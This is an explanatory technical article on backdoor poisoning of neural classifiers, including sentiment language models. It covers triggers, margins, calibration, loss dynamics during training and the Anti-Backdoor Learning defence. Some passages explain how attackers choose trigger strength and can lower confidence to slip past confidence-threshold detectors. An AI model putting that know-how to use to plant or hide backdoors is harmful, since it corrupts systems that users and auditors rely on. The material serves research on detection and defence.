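# Confidence and calibration distortions in backdoored neural classifiers

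## Backdoors, confidence and calibration: what is measured

A neural classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a film review, to one of a fixed list of classes. It learns to do this from training examples labeled with the correct class. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes the classifier return the class an attacker wants when an input contains a pattern the attacker chose in advance. The classifier handles other inputs normally. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by tampering with the training examples, which security researchers call poisoning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses that word for any adversarial attack at the training stage, and distinguishes attacks that degrade a model on all inputs from backdoor attacks, which corrupt its output on a small set of inputs. Routine performance metrics usually reveal general degradation but barely change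 when a model has a backdoor.

For every input, a classifier returns a probability for each class. In a backdoored model, these probabilities can look unusual even when the accuracy looks normal. Much of the work on detecting backdoors relies on this possibility.

### Six hundred altered digits

In *STRIP*, which proposes a detector for inputs carrying such a pattern, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) backdoored a small image network using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels. They took 600 of 50,000 training digits, stamped a nine-pixel square (1.15% of the image) into the bottom-right corner of each, and changed all 600 labels to 7. They then trained the network, which has about 80,000 adjustable parameters, on the altered and unaltered digits together. The trained model classified 98.86% of ordinary digits correctly. It classified 99.86%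 of stamped digits as 7, more or less regardless of the original digit.

The square is the *trigger* and 7 is the *target class*. The 600 altered training digits are *poisoned samples*. A stamped digit given to the trained model is a *triggered input*, and an unstamped one is a *clean input*. The *poisoning rate* is the share of training examples the attacker altered, here 600 in 50,000, or 1.2%. (Gao and colleagues also write that the training set contained 44,000 clean digits alongside the 600, which does not add up to 50,000. Those figures would give a rate of 1.3%.) *Clean accuracy* is the share of clean inputs that the model classifies correctly. The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. It excludes stamped 7s because the model may classify them as 7 by recognizing the digit rather than responding to the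 trigger.

Both rates should be compared with those of a clean model. The same network trained without poison scored 98.62% on ordinary digits, slightly below the backdoored copy, but chance variation between training runs could well explain the difference. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a backdoor with a different trigger lowered accuracy by about one point (from 88.27% to 87.23%) and succeeded every time. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also compares the backdoored model with its clean counterpart on the same triggered inputs. This is good practice because a patch over part of an image will cause some mistakes in any model.

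The network learns to use the square because a stamped 3 with the label 7 is mislabelled, and only the square connects the image with its label. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020), a survey of poisoning, describes the trigger as an easy-to-learn feature that the model comes to rely on for exactly these images. The survey also covers "clean-label" attacks, in which the poisoned samples keep labels that look right to a human inspector.

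Backdoor attackers differ in how much of the training they control. In *BadNets*, one of the first demonstrations on deep networks, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) imagined a user who downloads a model or pays an outside firm to train one. The user tests the model on private held-out data and accepts it if its accuracy reaches some target. The attacker therefore wants the model to meet that target and to change its output whenever the trigger is present. In their street-sign experiment, one trigger was a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign, and accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%. Their attacker could change anything about the training, but Goldblum and colleagues cite work from the same year in which the attacker contributed poisoned samples and had no other access to training. For text, the trigger can be a single word. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*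 (2024) describes the standard method, in which the attacker inserts the word into a random subset of the training texts and switches their labels to the target label. The paper adds that an attacker who trains the model also sets the learning rate and the number of passes over the data.

### From scores to loss and entropy

The accuracy check in the *BadNets* scenario uses only the class that comes out on top. To see what it leaves out, take a classifier with three classes, A, B and C. Its last layer produces one raw score per class, a *logit*, which can be any real number. The *softmax* function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

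$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a model gives class A a logit of 2 and two other classes logits of 1 and 0. The exponentials of these logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The model predicts A, and its *confidence* is the top probability, 0.665. The *logit margin* of a class is its logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, so A has a margin of 2 − 1 = 1.

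Training adjusts the network to reduce the *cross-entropy loss*, which for one example is $-\ln p_y$, where $y$ is the class on the label. If the label is A, the loss is −ln 0.665 = 0.41. If the label is B, it is 1.41. *Prediction entropy* leaves the label out altogether and describes how widely the model spreads its probability:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here it comes to 1.20 bits. The maximum for three classes, with a third of the probability on each, is 1.58 bits.

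Now raise the logit of A by 10 and leave the other two alone.

| Quantity | Logits 2, 1, 0 | Logits 12, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | A | A |
| Confidence | 0.665 | 0.99998 |
| Logit margin of A | 1 | 11 |
| Loss if the label is A | 0.41 | 0.00002 |
| Loss if the label is B | 1.41 | 11.00 |
| Prediction entropy (bits) | 1.20 | 0.0004 |

The right-hand column is a *saturated prediction*, meaning that the top probability is so close to 1 that the entropy is close to 0. An accuracy test gives the same result for both columns. Confidence also barely changes at this end of the scale, since raising the margin from 11 to 20 changes it only in the fifth decimal place. The margin keeps growing, so it is better for comparing predictions that are all nearly certain.

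The two loss rows matter for poisoning because a low loss means that the model's prediction matches the label, and the attacker chooses the labels of poisoned images. When a stamped 3 is labeled 7, training computes the loss against 7. A model that has learned the trigger therefore gets a tiny loss on that image even though it misidentifies the digit.

### Calibration and its error

A confidence of 0.8 is useful if predictions made at that level turn out right about 80% of the time. *Calibration* is this agreement between confidence and the observed rate of correct answers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, state the ideal as

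$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0, 1],$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. No finite test set can verify this for every value of $p$, so researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence. A *reliability diagram* plots the accuracy in each bin against confidence. A perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal and an overconfident one falls below it. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, which can mislead when nearly all of them sit in the top bin.

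The *expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number and weights each bin by its size. With $n$ predictions in $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|,$$

where acc is the accuracy in a bin and conf its average confidence. Take 100 predictions and two bins, one for confidence up to 0.5 and one for anything higher. The lower bin holds 20 predictions with an average confidence of 0.40, of which 9 are right: accuracy 0.45, gap 0.05. The upper bin holds 80 with an average confidence of 0.95, of which 68 are right: accuracy 0.85, gap 0.10. The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.09, or 9%.

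The model in this example is slightly underconfident in the lower bin and overconfident in the upper one, and both gaps increase its ECE. Two models can therefore have the same ECE of 9% even if one is overconfident and the other underconfident, and only the reliability diagram or the signed gaps will show the difference.

### Clean networks are miscalibrated too

Guo and colleagues measured ECE with 15 bins on unattacked image and text classifiers. It was typically between 4% and 10%, and the image networks of the time tended to be overconfident. A 110-layer ResNet, then a leading design for image recognition, had an ECE of 4.6% on CIFAR-10 and 16.53% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. LeNet, a five-layer network of a 1990s design, had an ECE of 4.85% on CIFAR-100 but was less accurate. Greater depth and width, batch normalization and a weaker penalty on large weights were all associated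 with worse calibration, though Guo and colleagues did not claim causation.

Their explanation is that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by raising its confidence, which means moving from the left column towards the right in the table of logits above. In one of their training runs, the loss on test data rose while test error fell from 29% to 27%, so the network was estimating its chance of being right less accurately even as it got better at picking the class.

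They also found an easy repair, *temperature scaling*, which divides all logits by one number $T$ fitted on held-out data. With $T = 2$, the logits 2, 1, 0 become 1, 0.5, 0, and confidence drops from 0.665 to 0.51 while the prediction stays A. Temperature scaling reduced the ResNet's calibration error on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%. Anyone who supplies a model can use the same method to shift its general level of confidence without changing any of its predictions.

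Clean models are no longer reliably overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three designs from 2022 and 2023 (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones on ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand classes. The newer models were more accurate and tended to be underconfident. ConvNeXt reached 86.2% accuracy with an ECE of 9.4%, while an older Vision Transformer reached 81.8% with an ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced these errors to 1.6% and 2.1%, respectively. When the test images differed moderately from the training images, calibration error fell for the newer models and rose for the older ones, apparently because the shift raised confidence relative to accuracy, which offset the newer models' initial underconfidence.

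Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the reversal, which could be architecture, the scale of pretraining or the training recipe. The reversal also did not hold on four sets of medical images, where convolutional designs, both old and new, were better calibrated. The percentages from the two papers are not strictly comparable, because Hekler and colleagues used bins with equal numbers of predictions and Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width.

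An ECE of 5% in a downloaded CIFAR-10 ResNet is not suspicious, since an unattacked one had 4.6%. Evidence of distortion has to come from a comparison with a clean model of the same architecture, trained on the same task in the same way. For a recent pretrained model, that clean baseline may be underconfident rather than overconfident.

### Three measurements that are easy to confuse

"Backdoors distort confidence" can refer to three separate claims: that the model is unusually certain about triggered inputs, that its probabilities on clean inputs have become less reliable, or that it fits poisoned samples unusually well during training. For example, a digit classifier whose trigger is a square could give near-total confidence on every image with the square and still be as well calibrated on ordinary digits as the same model trained without the backdoor, because the clean test set contains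 no squares.

Researchers measure confidence on triggered inputs by running them through a trained model and recording the predicted probabilities, often after perturbing the inputs to see whether the predictions hold. Auditors who have no triggered inputs look for abnormal margins in the model itself. To measure calibration on clean inputs, researchers train poisoned and unpoisoned versions of the same network and compare their expected calibration error (ECE) and reliability diagrams on unaltered test data. To study training loss, they record each example's loss during training and check whether the poisoned examples have unusual values.

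Which of these measurements a defender can use depends on what they have access to. A company that trains on data scraped from the web has the poisoned samples, though it doesn't know which they are, and can track their losses. A user who downloads a finished model usually has only that model and some clean examples. Gao and colleagues assume the defender is in this second position and has never seen the trigger.

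Measured calibration on triggered inputs depends on which labels are used for scoring. Suppose a model classifies every stamped digit as a 7 with a confidence of 0.999. Its ECE is 99.9% when scored against the digits actually drawn, excluding real 7s, because its accuracy is zero, but only 0.1% when scored against the attacker's label. Neither figure is very informative unless the paper states which labels it used.

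Triggered inputs do not always produce high confidence. *When Backdoors Speak* (2024) examined backdoored language models that judged the sentiment of film reviews, and used a probe to read the model's provisional prediction at each layer. In the final layers, the top probability was markedly lower for triggered reviews than for clean ones. A language model spreads its probability over a whole vocabulary of possible next words, so the comparison with a ten-class image network is loose. Still, the result is reason to measure confidence on triggered inputs for each kind of model and attack, rather than assume near-certainty. A detector that flags the most confident predictions would have tended to flag clean reviews here.

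## Theory: why a trigger pushes predictions towards certainty

In most attacks, every poisoned sample carries the target label. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, all 600 stamped digits in the training data had the label 7, so a model that matched those data perfectly would give class 7 a probability of 1 whenever the square was present. Near-certainty about a triggered input is therefore accurate when measured against the attacker's labels.

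The cross-entropy loss pulls training in the same direction. Suppose that a share $q$ of the training images with a trigger have the target label $t$, that the rest keep their true label $s$, and that nothing else in the images helps to tell the two groups apart. The average loss on these images is

$$-q \ln p_t - (1-q) \ln p_s,$$

which is lowest when $p_t = q$ and $p_s = 1-q$. With $q = 0.9$, the best-fitting confidence is 0.9, which corresponds to a margin of ln 9, or about 2.2, and any larger margin makes the average loss worse. With $q = 1$ the second term disappears. Every increase in the margin then lowers the loss a little further, and no finite margin brings it to zero. In practice the margin stops growing because training ends, or because a penalty on large weights costs more than the remaining gain.

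This argument also applies to clean images. Each has exactly one label, and Guo and colleagues explained ordinary overconfidence in much the same way. The labels alone therefore explain why a triggered input gets high confidence, but not why it would get higher confidence than a clean one. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022), a paper on detecting backdoors in trained models, attributes the difference to repetition. The trigger is the same in every poisoned sample, whereas the features of a class such as "bird" change with the species, the angle and the light. A large response to the trigger therefore improves the fit on all the poisoned samples at once. Wang and colleagues call this overfitting and expect it to raise the target class's logit and lower all the others.

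### The trigger has to outweigh the image

Wang and colleagues also give a short derivation for a linear classifier, the simplest case. Each class $c$ has a weight vector $\mathbf{w}_c$, and its logit for an input $\mathbf{x}$ is the dot product $\mathbf{w}_c^\top \mathbf{x}$. Assume that training ends with every training example classified correctly by a margin of at least $\tau$. Now take a clean image $\mathbf{x}_s$ from class $s$. The attacker makes a poisoned copy by adding a trigger $\mathbf{v}$ to its pixel values and changing its label to $t$, and the training set contains both versions. For the clean image, the assumption gives

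$$(\mathbf{w}_s - \mathbf{w}_t)^\top \mathbf{x}_s \ge \tau,$$

and for the poisoned copy it gives

$$(\mathbf{w}_t - \mathbf{w}_s)^\top (\mathbf{x}_s + \mathbf{v}) \ge \tau.$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels the image and leaves the trigger by itself:

$$(\mathbf{w}_t - \mathbf{w}_s)^\top \mathbf{v} \ge 2\tau.$$

If $\tau$ is 5, the true class leads the target by at least 5 on the clean image. The trigger has to cancel that lead and give the target a lead of 5, so it contributes at least 10. If the true class leads by 8 on a particular image, the trigger has to contribute at least 13.

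The 2τ is the trigger's contribution to the margin. The triggered image itself is guaranteed a margin of only τ, the same as a clean image, because the rest of the contribution cancels the true class's lead. If someone adds the trigger to a training image that already belongs to the target class, there is no opposing lead to cancel, so the image's own lead of at least τ and the trigger's 2τ add up to a lead of at least 3τ over class $s$. When the attacker has poisoned images from every other class, the target class has this lead over all of them. This is why Wang and colleagues look for a backdoor by searching for the largest margin that each class can reach.

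The derivation is correct, but its factor of two applies to any two well-fitted examples of different classes, so it is not specific to triggers. The same two inequalities show that replacing a clean training image from class $b$ with one from class $a$ moves the margin by at least 2τ. A trigger differs in its small size. A nine-pixel patch has an effect that otherwise takes a different image, so the margin changes very steeply in the direction of the trigger.

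Wang and colleagues also compare the minimum of 2τ for the trigger with the minimum of τ for legitimate samples. A higher minimum doesn't prove a higher value, since clean images may far exceed their minimum. So for deep networks, they write that one will "likely observe" an abnormally large margin for the target class, and they support this with experiments.

The assumptions also exclude some attacks. A patch that overwrites pixels changes each image differently, so no single vector $\mathbf{v}$ describes it, although the inequalities still hold for each image separately. In a clean-label attack, the attacker never relabels an image from another class, so the second inequality does not apply.

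### From margin to confidence

Suppose a model has ten classes and the nine losing classes all have the same logit, $m$ below the winner's. The softmax formula then reduces to

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + 9e^{-m}}.$$

For a given margin $m$, confidence is lowest when all nine rivals are tied. It is highest when one rival is $m$ below the winner and the other eight are so far below that they receive almost no probability, which replaces the 9 in the formula with a 1.

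| Logit margin | Confidence, nine equal rivals | Confidence, one serious rival | Entropy in bits, nine equal rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.2% | 73.1% | 3.22 |
| 2 | 45.1% | 88.1% | 2.73 |
| 5 | 94.3% | 99.3% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 99.96% | 99.995% | 0.006 |
| 15 | 99.9997% | 99.99997% | 0.00006 |

If τ is 5, doubling the margin from τ to 2τ raises the worst-case confidence from 94.3% to 99.96%. If τ is 0.5, a margin of 2τ can leave the confidence at 23%. The bound therefore implies near-certainty only for a model that already fits its training data by large margins, as many image classifiers do. But when τ is 10 or more, the confidence rounds to 100% on both clean and triggered inputs.

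### How the margin depends on the size of the trigger

The 2τ bound does not depend on the trigger's strength or the number of poisoned samples. Two theories from 2026 include both factors. They simplify the data to two classes whose examples form Gaussian clouds around opposite centres. The attacker takes some examples from one class, shifts them by a trigger of strength α in a fixed direction, and relabels them as the other class.

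Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, wanted to know whether a model becomes easier to backdoor when it can learn its own features. They studied a single artificial neuron with the output

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x} + \frac{\beta}{2} (\mathbf{u}^\top \mathbf{x})^2 + c,$$

where the sign of $f$ gives the predicted class. With β fixed at zero this is a linear classifier, which stands in for networks whose internal features hardly move during training (the "lazy" regime). With β free and $\mathbf{u}$ pointing along the trigger, the neuron has a learned feature that responds to the trigger. They fitted the neuron by least squares, with +1 and −1 as the values to predict, and solved for its weights exactly.

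Let π be the poisoned share of the source class, and let $A$ be the size of the trigger relative to the natural spread of the data. The source class makes up half of all examples, so π is twice the poisoning rate. In the linear model, the poisoned examples shift the weights along the trigger direction, towards the target class, by an amount proportional to π$A$. The trigger moves a test input a distance $A$ in the same direction, so its term in the margin grows as π$A^2$. The squared feature is about $A^2$ on poisoned examples, and least squares gives it a coefficient proportional to π$A^2$. The feature is also about $A^2$ on a triggered test input, so its term in the margin grows as π$A^4$.

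Doubling the trigger's strength thus multiplies its effect by 4 in the linear model and multiplies the learned feature's term by 16. For small π, the learned feature contributes $A^2/2$ times as much as the linear term, or eight times as much at $A = 4$. With a hundredth of the poison, an attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong for the same effect on the linear model, but only about 3.2 times as strong for the model with a learned feature. Clean accuracy changes only in proportion to π², so an accuracy check would show almost no change in either model.

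These growth rates hold while the trigger's total effect is small, and then the effect levels off. Squared loss penalizes an output of −3 for a label of −1 as much as an output of +1, so overshooting the label has no benefit. As the trigger grows without limit, the average output on triggered inputs approaches the target label, −1. In one of Seddik and Seddik's standard examples, the unpoisoned model has a clean accuracy of 93.3%. Their formulas then give an average output of ±0.69 on clean inputs, while the attack success rate can rise to about 98.5% when π is small. With a strong trigger, the average output is therefore further from zero on triggered inputs than on clean ones, but it remains bounded. The output is also not a probability, so the theory has no direct implication for softmax confidence. Cross-entropy does not penalize overshooting, so only a limit on the weights would restrain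 it.

In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the trigger differs in strength between training and testing. This can happen because an attacker can make the trigger as strong as they like in training images, but a sticker on a real stop sign has to stay small. They analysed regularized linear models, including logistic regression, which uses the two-class form of cross-entropy. They let the number of input dimensions grow in proportion to the number of training examples, since neither is negligible relative to the other in image data. They also assumed that the trigger's direction is unrelated to the difference between the classes.

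Their central quantity is the model's alignment with the trigger, meaning how much weight it places on the trigger's direction. For squared loss it follows, to leading order,

$$h_v(\alpha) = \frac{A_v\,\alpha}{B + C\alpha^2},$$

where $A_v$, $B$ and $C$ are positive constants set by the data, the penalty on the weights and the poisoning rate. The alignment rises at first, peaks at a strength of $\sqrt{B/C}$ and then falls towards zero. Flynn and colleagues proved that it also peaks at a finite strength for logistic loss, and that beyond the peak it shrinks at least as fast as (log α)/α.

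A boldly stamped training example is easy to classify. Even a small weight on the trigger places the example far on the target class's side of the decision boundary, so its loss becomes tiny and further training barely increases the weight. The model therefore barely responds to the faint trigger that the attacker uses later. Clean accuracy also improves, because the poisoned examples interfere less with fitting the clean ones.

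### Whether the two theories conflict

In Seddik and Seddik's theory, the trigger's effect grows with the square or the fourth power of its strength. In Flynn and colleagues' theory, a stronger training trigger weakens the effect. The results differ because Seddik and Seddik use the same trigger strength in training and at test time, while Flynn and colleagues hold the test trigger fixed.

In a linear model, the trigger contributes its strength at test time multiplied by the alignment. For a matched trigger, that means multiplying Flynn and colleagues' formula by α, which gives

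$$\alpha\, h_v(\alpha) = \frac{A_v\,\alpha^2}{B + C\alpha^2}.$$

As in Seddik and Seddik's linear model, this grows as the square of the strength and in proportion to the poisoning rate when α is small, and levels off when α is large. The table shows both cases, calculated from the same formula. It gives the training trigger's strength as a multiple of the strength at which the alignment peaks.

| Training trigger (1 = strength at the peak) | Effect of a fixed test trigger, as a share of its maximum | Effect of a matched test trigger, as a share of its limit |
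|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 47% | 94% |

A fixed test trigger would also lose its effect on the quadratic neuron, because in Seddik and Seddik's exact solution the coefficient of the learned feature first grows as $A^2$ and eventually shrinks as $1/A^2$. With logistic loss, the effect of a matched trigger can keep growing under Flynn and colleagues' bound, but no faster than the logarithm of its strength. An attacker who uses a strong trigger on training images and a faint one on test images should therefore expect smaller margins and lower confidence than one who uses the same strength for both.

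Flynn and colleagues prove, for squared loss, that a trigger of given strength works best along the direction in which the data vary least, because little in the classifier counteracts it there. Seddik and Seddik's formula agrees, although they write that a trigger is more effective where the data vary a lot. The formula measures the trigger direction $\mathbf{v}$ by $\sqrt{\mathbf{v}^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mathbf{v}}$, where Σ is the covariance of the data within a class. This equals 0.5 if the variance along the trigger is 4 and 2 if the variance is 0.25, so the trigger in the low-variance direction is the more effective one. The verbal description seems to be a slip.

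### What has support from trained networks

Wang and colleagues first illustrated their claim with a network small enough to plot. They drew 500 training points for each of three classes in two dimensions, added either 10 or 100 poisoned points, and trained a network with three hidden layers. Clean accuracy was close to 91% in both cases. The attack succeeded on 92% of triggered test points with 10 poisoned points and on 99% with 100. The target class could reach a much larger margin than the other two classes in both cases, and the effect was more obvious with 100 poisoned points. On full-size image networks, their detector identified the target class by its unusually large margin in most of the backdoored models.

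Their explanation of how the margin arises has weaker support. They attribute the raised target logit to neurons with abnormally large activations, and capping activations disabled most of the backdoors they tried. But capping worked poorly against a faint chessboard pattern spread over the whole image, which produced internal activations only slightly larger than those from clean images. Most models with this backdoor still had an unusually large margin for the target class, so a large margin can apparently arise without abnormally large activations, perhaps from many small contributions.

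Flynn and colleagues checked their predictions on an 18-layer ResNet trained to separate two CIFAR-10 classes. They poisoned 5% of the training set with a two-by-two-pixel trigger in a corner, kept the test trigger's strength at 0.5, varied the training trigger's strength and averaged over 25 runs. As the training trigger got stronger, attack success rose to a peak and then declined, while clean accuracy increased. In a separate test with the training strength held at 0.5, triggers along low-variance directions worked best. Logistic regression on real CIFAR-10 images closely followed the theoretical curves. The ResNet results are good evidence that the pattern holds outside linear models, at least for one architecture and one pair of classes.

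The evidence for the fourth-power law is weaker. Seddik and Seddik present results for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, but the budget tests that produced the predicted exponents used artificial data instead of the images. They estimated the mean and covariance of two classes from each dataset, drew 10,000 training points from Gaussian distributions with those parameters, and fitted the neuron to them. These points satisfy the theory's main assumption, so a close match was to be expected.

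They also trained a neural network in both regimes and found that it needed a smaller trigger when it learned its features, at every poisoning level they tried. This supports the ordering of the two regimes more than the exact power. One of their main comparisons is hard to interpret. On MNIST, the attack success rate was 97% with feature learning and 15% without it, but the two models' clean accuracies were 97% and 85%. Those accuracies should be almost identical under the theory, so the models evidently differed in more than their response to the trigger.

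Both 2026 papers tested their theories through accuracy, attack success or the trigger strength needed for a given success rate, all of which depend only on which class scores highest. Wang and colleagues did examine logits, but they searched for inputs that maximize the margin, and these may not resemble anything a user would submit. Direct measurements of confidence are therefore needed to support the step from a large margin to near-certainty on realistic triggered inputs.

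### Why certainty is common but avoidable

An attack succeeds when the target has the highest logit. Suppose that, on a clean image, the true class's logit exceeds the target's by 5. A trigger that shifts this difference by 5.1 towards the target is enough to change the prediction, and if the other classes have negligible probability, the model's confidence in the target is then about 52%. The larger figure of 2τ assumes that training fits poisoned examples with as large a margin as clean ones. Ordinary training tends to do so, for the reasons given above, but the definition of a backdoor does not require it.

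Training methods that limit how closely a model fits its data should reduce the margin. Wang and colleagues accept that this may happen under differentially private training, which restricts the influence of any single example. They argue that the margin should still be large, because the model has to respond to the trigger strongly enough to override the rest of the image. This is a sound argument that the trigger makes a large contribution, but a weaker one for high confidence, since the rest of the image may cancel most of that contribution.

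The attacker can also change the labels. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier attack that uses several triggers and relabels each triggered training image only with some probability. If 60% of the training images with a given trigger carry the target label, the calculation at the start of this section gives a best-fitting confidence of about 0.6. The attack was designed so that no single trigger would be very effective. At test time the attacker places all the triggers on one image, and the model again returns the target class with high confidence. An attacker who wanted lower confidence could use fewer triggers, but the attack would succeed less often.

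Finally, whoever supplies the model can lower its confidence by temperature scaling. With $T = 5$, a margin of 10 becomes 2, and confidence with nine equal rivals falls from 99.96% to 45.1%. Clean margins shrink by the same factor, so the target class keeps its relative advantage over the other classes. A test that flags confidence above a fixed threshold would miss this model, but comparing margins across its classes could still reveal the backdoor.

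Comparing margins across classes can also wrongly flag a clean model. Wang and colleagues note that a clean model can give one class an unusually large margin if the images in that class all share a nearly identical feature, or if the training set is severely imbalanced. In the first case, the shared feature works much like a trigger, and they know of no general way to distinguish it from a planted one.

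## Training records: low loss as a mark of poisoned samples

A large margin builds up gradually during training, and a defender who trains the model can track this by recording the loss on every example after each pass through the training data (an *epoch*). The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or have a set of clean images. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) used these losses to train a clean model on poisoned data. They assumed a defender who controls the whole training process but doesn't know which samples the attacker poisoned, or how many.

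### Poisoned loss usually falls first

Li and colleagues made nine poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, each using a different attack on 10% of the training set. They trained a small image network (WideResNet-16-1) on each version and plotted the average loss on poisoned and clean samples. Under all nine attacks, the loss fell much faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones in the first few epochs. Under six of them, the loss on poisoned samples was almost zero after two epochs, so the model was already nearly certain of the attacker's label on most of those samples. In a separate test with BadNets patches, a higher poisoning rate made the loss on poisoned samples fall faster.

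The loss fell more slowly under the other three attacks (SIG, feature collision and the latent backdoor attack). SIG adds a faint wave pattern to images that already belong to the target class. The other two optimize the poison against the network's internal features.

Li and colleagues also conclude that the loss falls faster for stronger attacks. Feature collision fits this, since its loss fell slowly and it had the lowest attack success rate of the nine (88.52%). But the loss also fell slowly for SIG and the latent backdoor, which both succeeded more than 99% of the time. Eight of the nine attacks had success rates too close to 100% to be much use for ranking them by strength, so the comparison between poisoning rates is better evidence.

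### Why the trigger is easier to learn

Wang and colleagues attributed the trigger's large margin to its repetition across poisoned samples. The same repetition can speed up learning because it gives those samples similar gradients, which determine how each example changes the model's weights. Suppose that, for one weight, three poisoned samples give gradients of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and three clean samples give 2.0, −2.0 and 0.3. The poisoned gradients add up to 3.0. Two of the clean gradients are about twice as large, but they cancel out, so the clean total is only 0.3.

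In *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark of 20 attacks and 32 defences, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured this agreement between gradients with the *gradient signal-to-noise ratio*, the squared mean of the gradients divided by their variance. In the example, the ratio is 150 for the poisoned samples and about 0.004 for the clean ones. When Wu and colleagues tested the Blend attack, which mixes a faint second image into the whole picture, the ratio was much larger for poisoned samples at every poisoning rate and trigger strength they tried, especially in early epochs. The poisoned samples also had larger gradients. But at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, there were too few of them to dominate the updates, no matter how well their gradients agreed.

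If the trigger is a simple feature, a very simple network should be able to learn it. Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) by adding a two-layer side branch to a WideResNet. The branch ran directly from the image to the final classifier, and the model averaged its predictions with those of the main network. In the first epochs, under each of five attacks, the side branch had a higher attack success rate and lower clean accuracy than the main network.

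They also compared the size of the gradients at the two branches' outputs. Before training, the ratio was about 1 for all samples. Within six epochs, the side branch's gradients on samples poisoned with BadNets were over 20 times as large as the main network's, and on samples poisoned with SIG they were over 1,000 times as large. On clean samples the ratio stayed near 1.

This supports the idea that a model can learn a trigger through a shortcut. It doesn't isolate simplicity as the cause, because Zhu and colleagues also gave the side branch an attention layer, which helps it focus on small recurring patterns. They also note that without intervention, the main network eventually learns the trigger too.

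### From low loss to a cleaner model

Li and colleagues give two reasons why deleting the samples with the lowest loss after a few epochs fails as a defence. Some poisoned samples can still have a high loss when the average poisoned loss is near zero, and two of the attacks they studied can succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned samples. Waiting longer doesn't help, because after about 20 epochs many clean samples have a low loss too. In their BadNets test on CIFAR-10, only 26% of the lowest-loss samples at epoch 20 were poisoned, compared with the 10% expected from a random selection.

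Their method, Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), therefore changes the loss so that clean samples can't easily sink below a floor, γ. For the first 20 epochs, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{early}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\big[\operatorname{sign}(\ell(x,y) - \gamma)\,\ell(x,y)\big],$$

where $D$ is the full training set and $\ell(x,y)$ is the cross-entropy loss on one example. Above the floor, the sign is +1 and training lowers the loss as usual. Below it, the sign is −1, and training raises the loss instead. The default floor is 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the label.

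Applied literally, the formula also raises the loss of a poisoned sample that drops below 0.5. Li and colleagues write that these samples escape because their loss falls so quickly, but they don't explain what keeps it low afterwards. A likely reason is that the gradient shrinks as confidence grows. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the label's logit is $p_y - 1$, so its size falls from 0.38 at a loss of 0.48 ($p_y = 0.62$) to 0.04 at a loss of 0.04 ($p_y = 0.96$). A loss that is already far below 0.5 therefore rises slowly.

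At epoch 20, the defender isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest loss, or 500 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10. The final stage trains the model to fit the remaining samples while raising the loss on the isolated ones, a step known as *unlearning*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{late}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \hat{D}_c}[\ell(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \hat{D}_b}[\ell(x,y)].$$

$\hat{D}_b$ is the isolated set and $\hat{D}_c$ is everything else. In the general description, unlearning starts immediately after isolation. In the experiments, however, Li and colleagues first trained for another 60 epochs on the full dataset to recover clean accuracy, then unlearned for 20 epochs at a very low learning rate.

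The following example illustrates both steps with six training images, of which A, B and C are poisoned. The losses are invented, and the defender isolates the two images with the lowest losses.

| Sample | Loss at epoch 20, ordinary training | Loss at epoch 20, floor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A, poisoned | 0.010 | 0.04 |
| B, poisoned | 0.020 | 0.08 |
| C, poisoned | 0.050 | 0.60 |
| D, clean and easy | 0.005 | 0.48 |
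| E, clean | 0.030 | 0.52 |
| F, clean and hard | 0.400 | 0.90 |

After ordinary training, D and A have the two lowest losses, so half of the isolated set is clean. With the floor, the defender isolates A and B and misses C. The average loss is 0.06 on the isolated samples and 0.625 on the other four, so the unlearning objective starts at 0.625 − 0.06 = 0.565.

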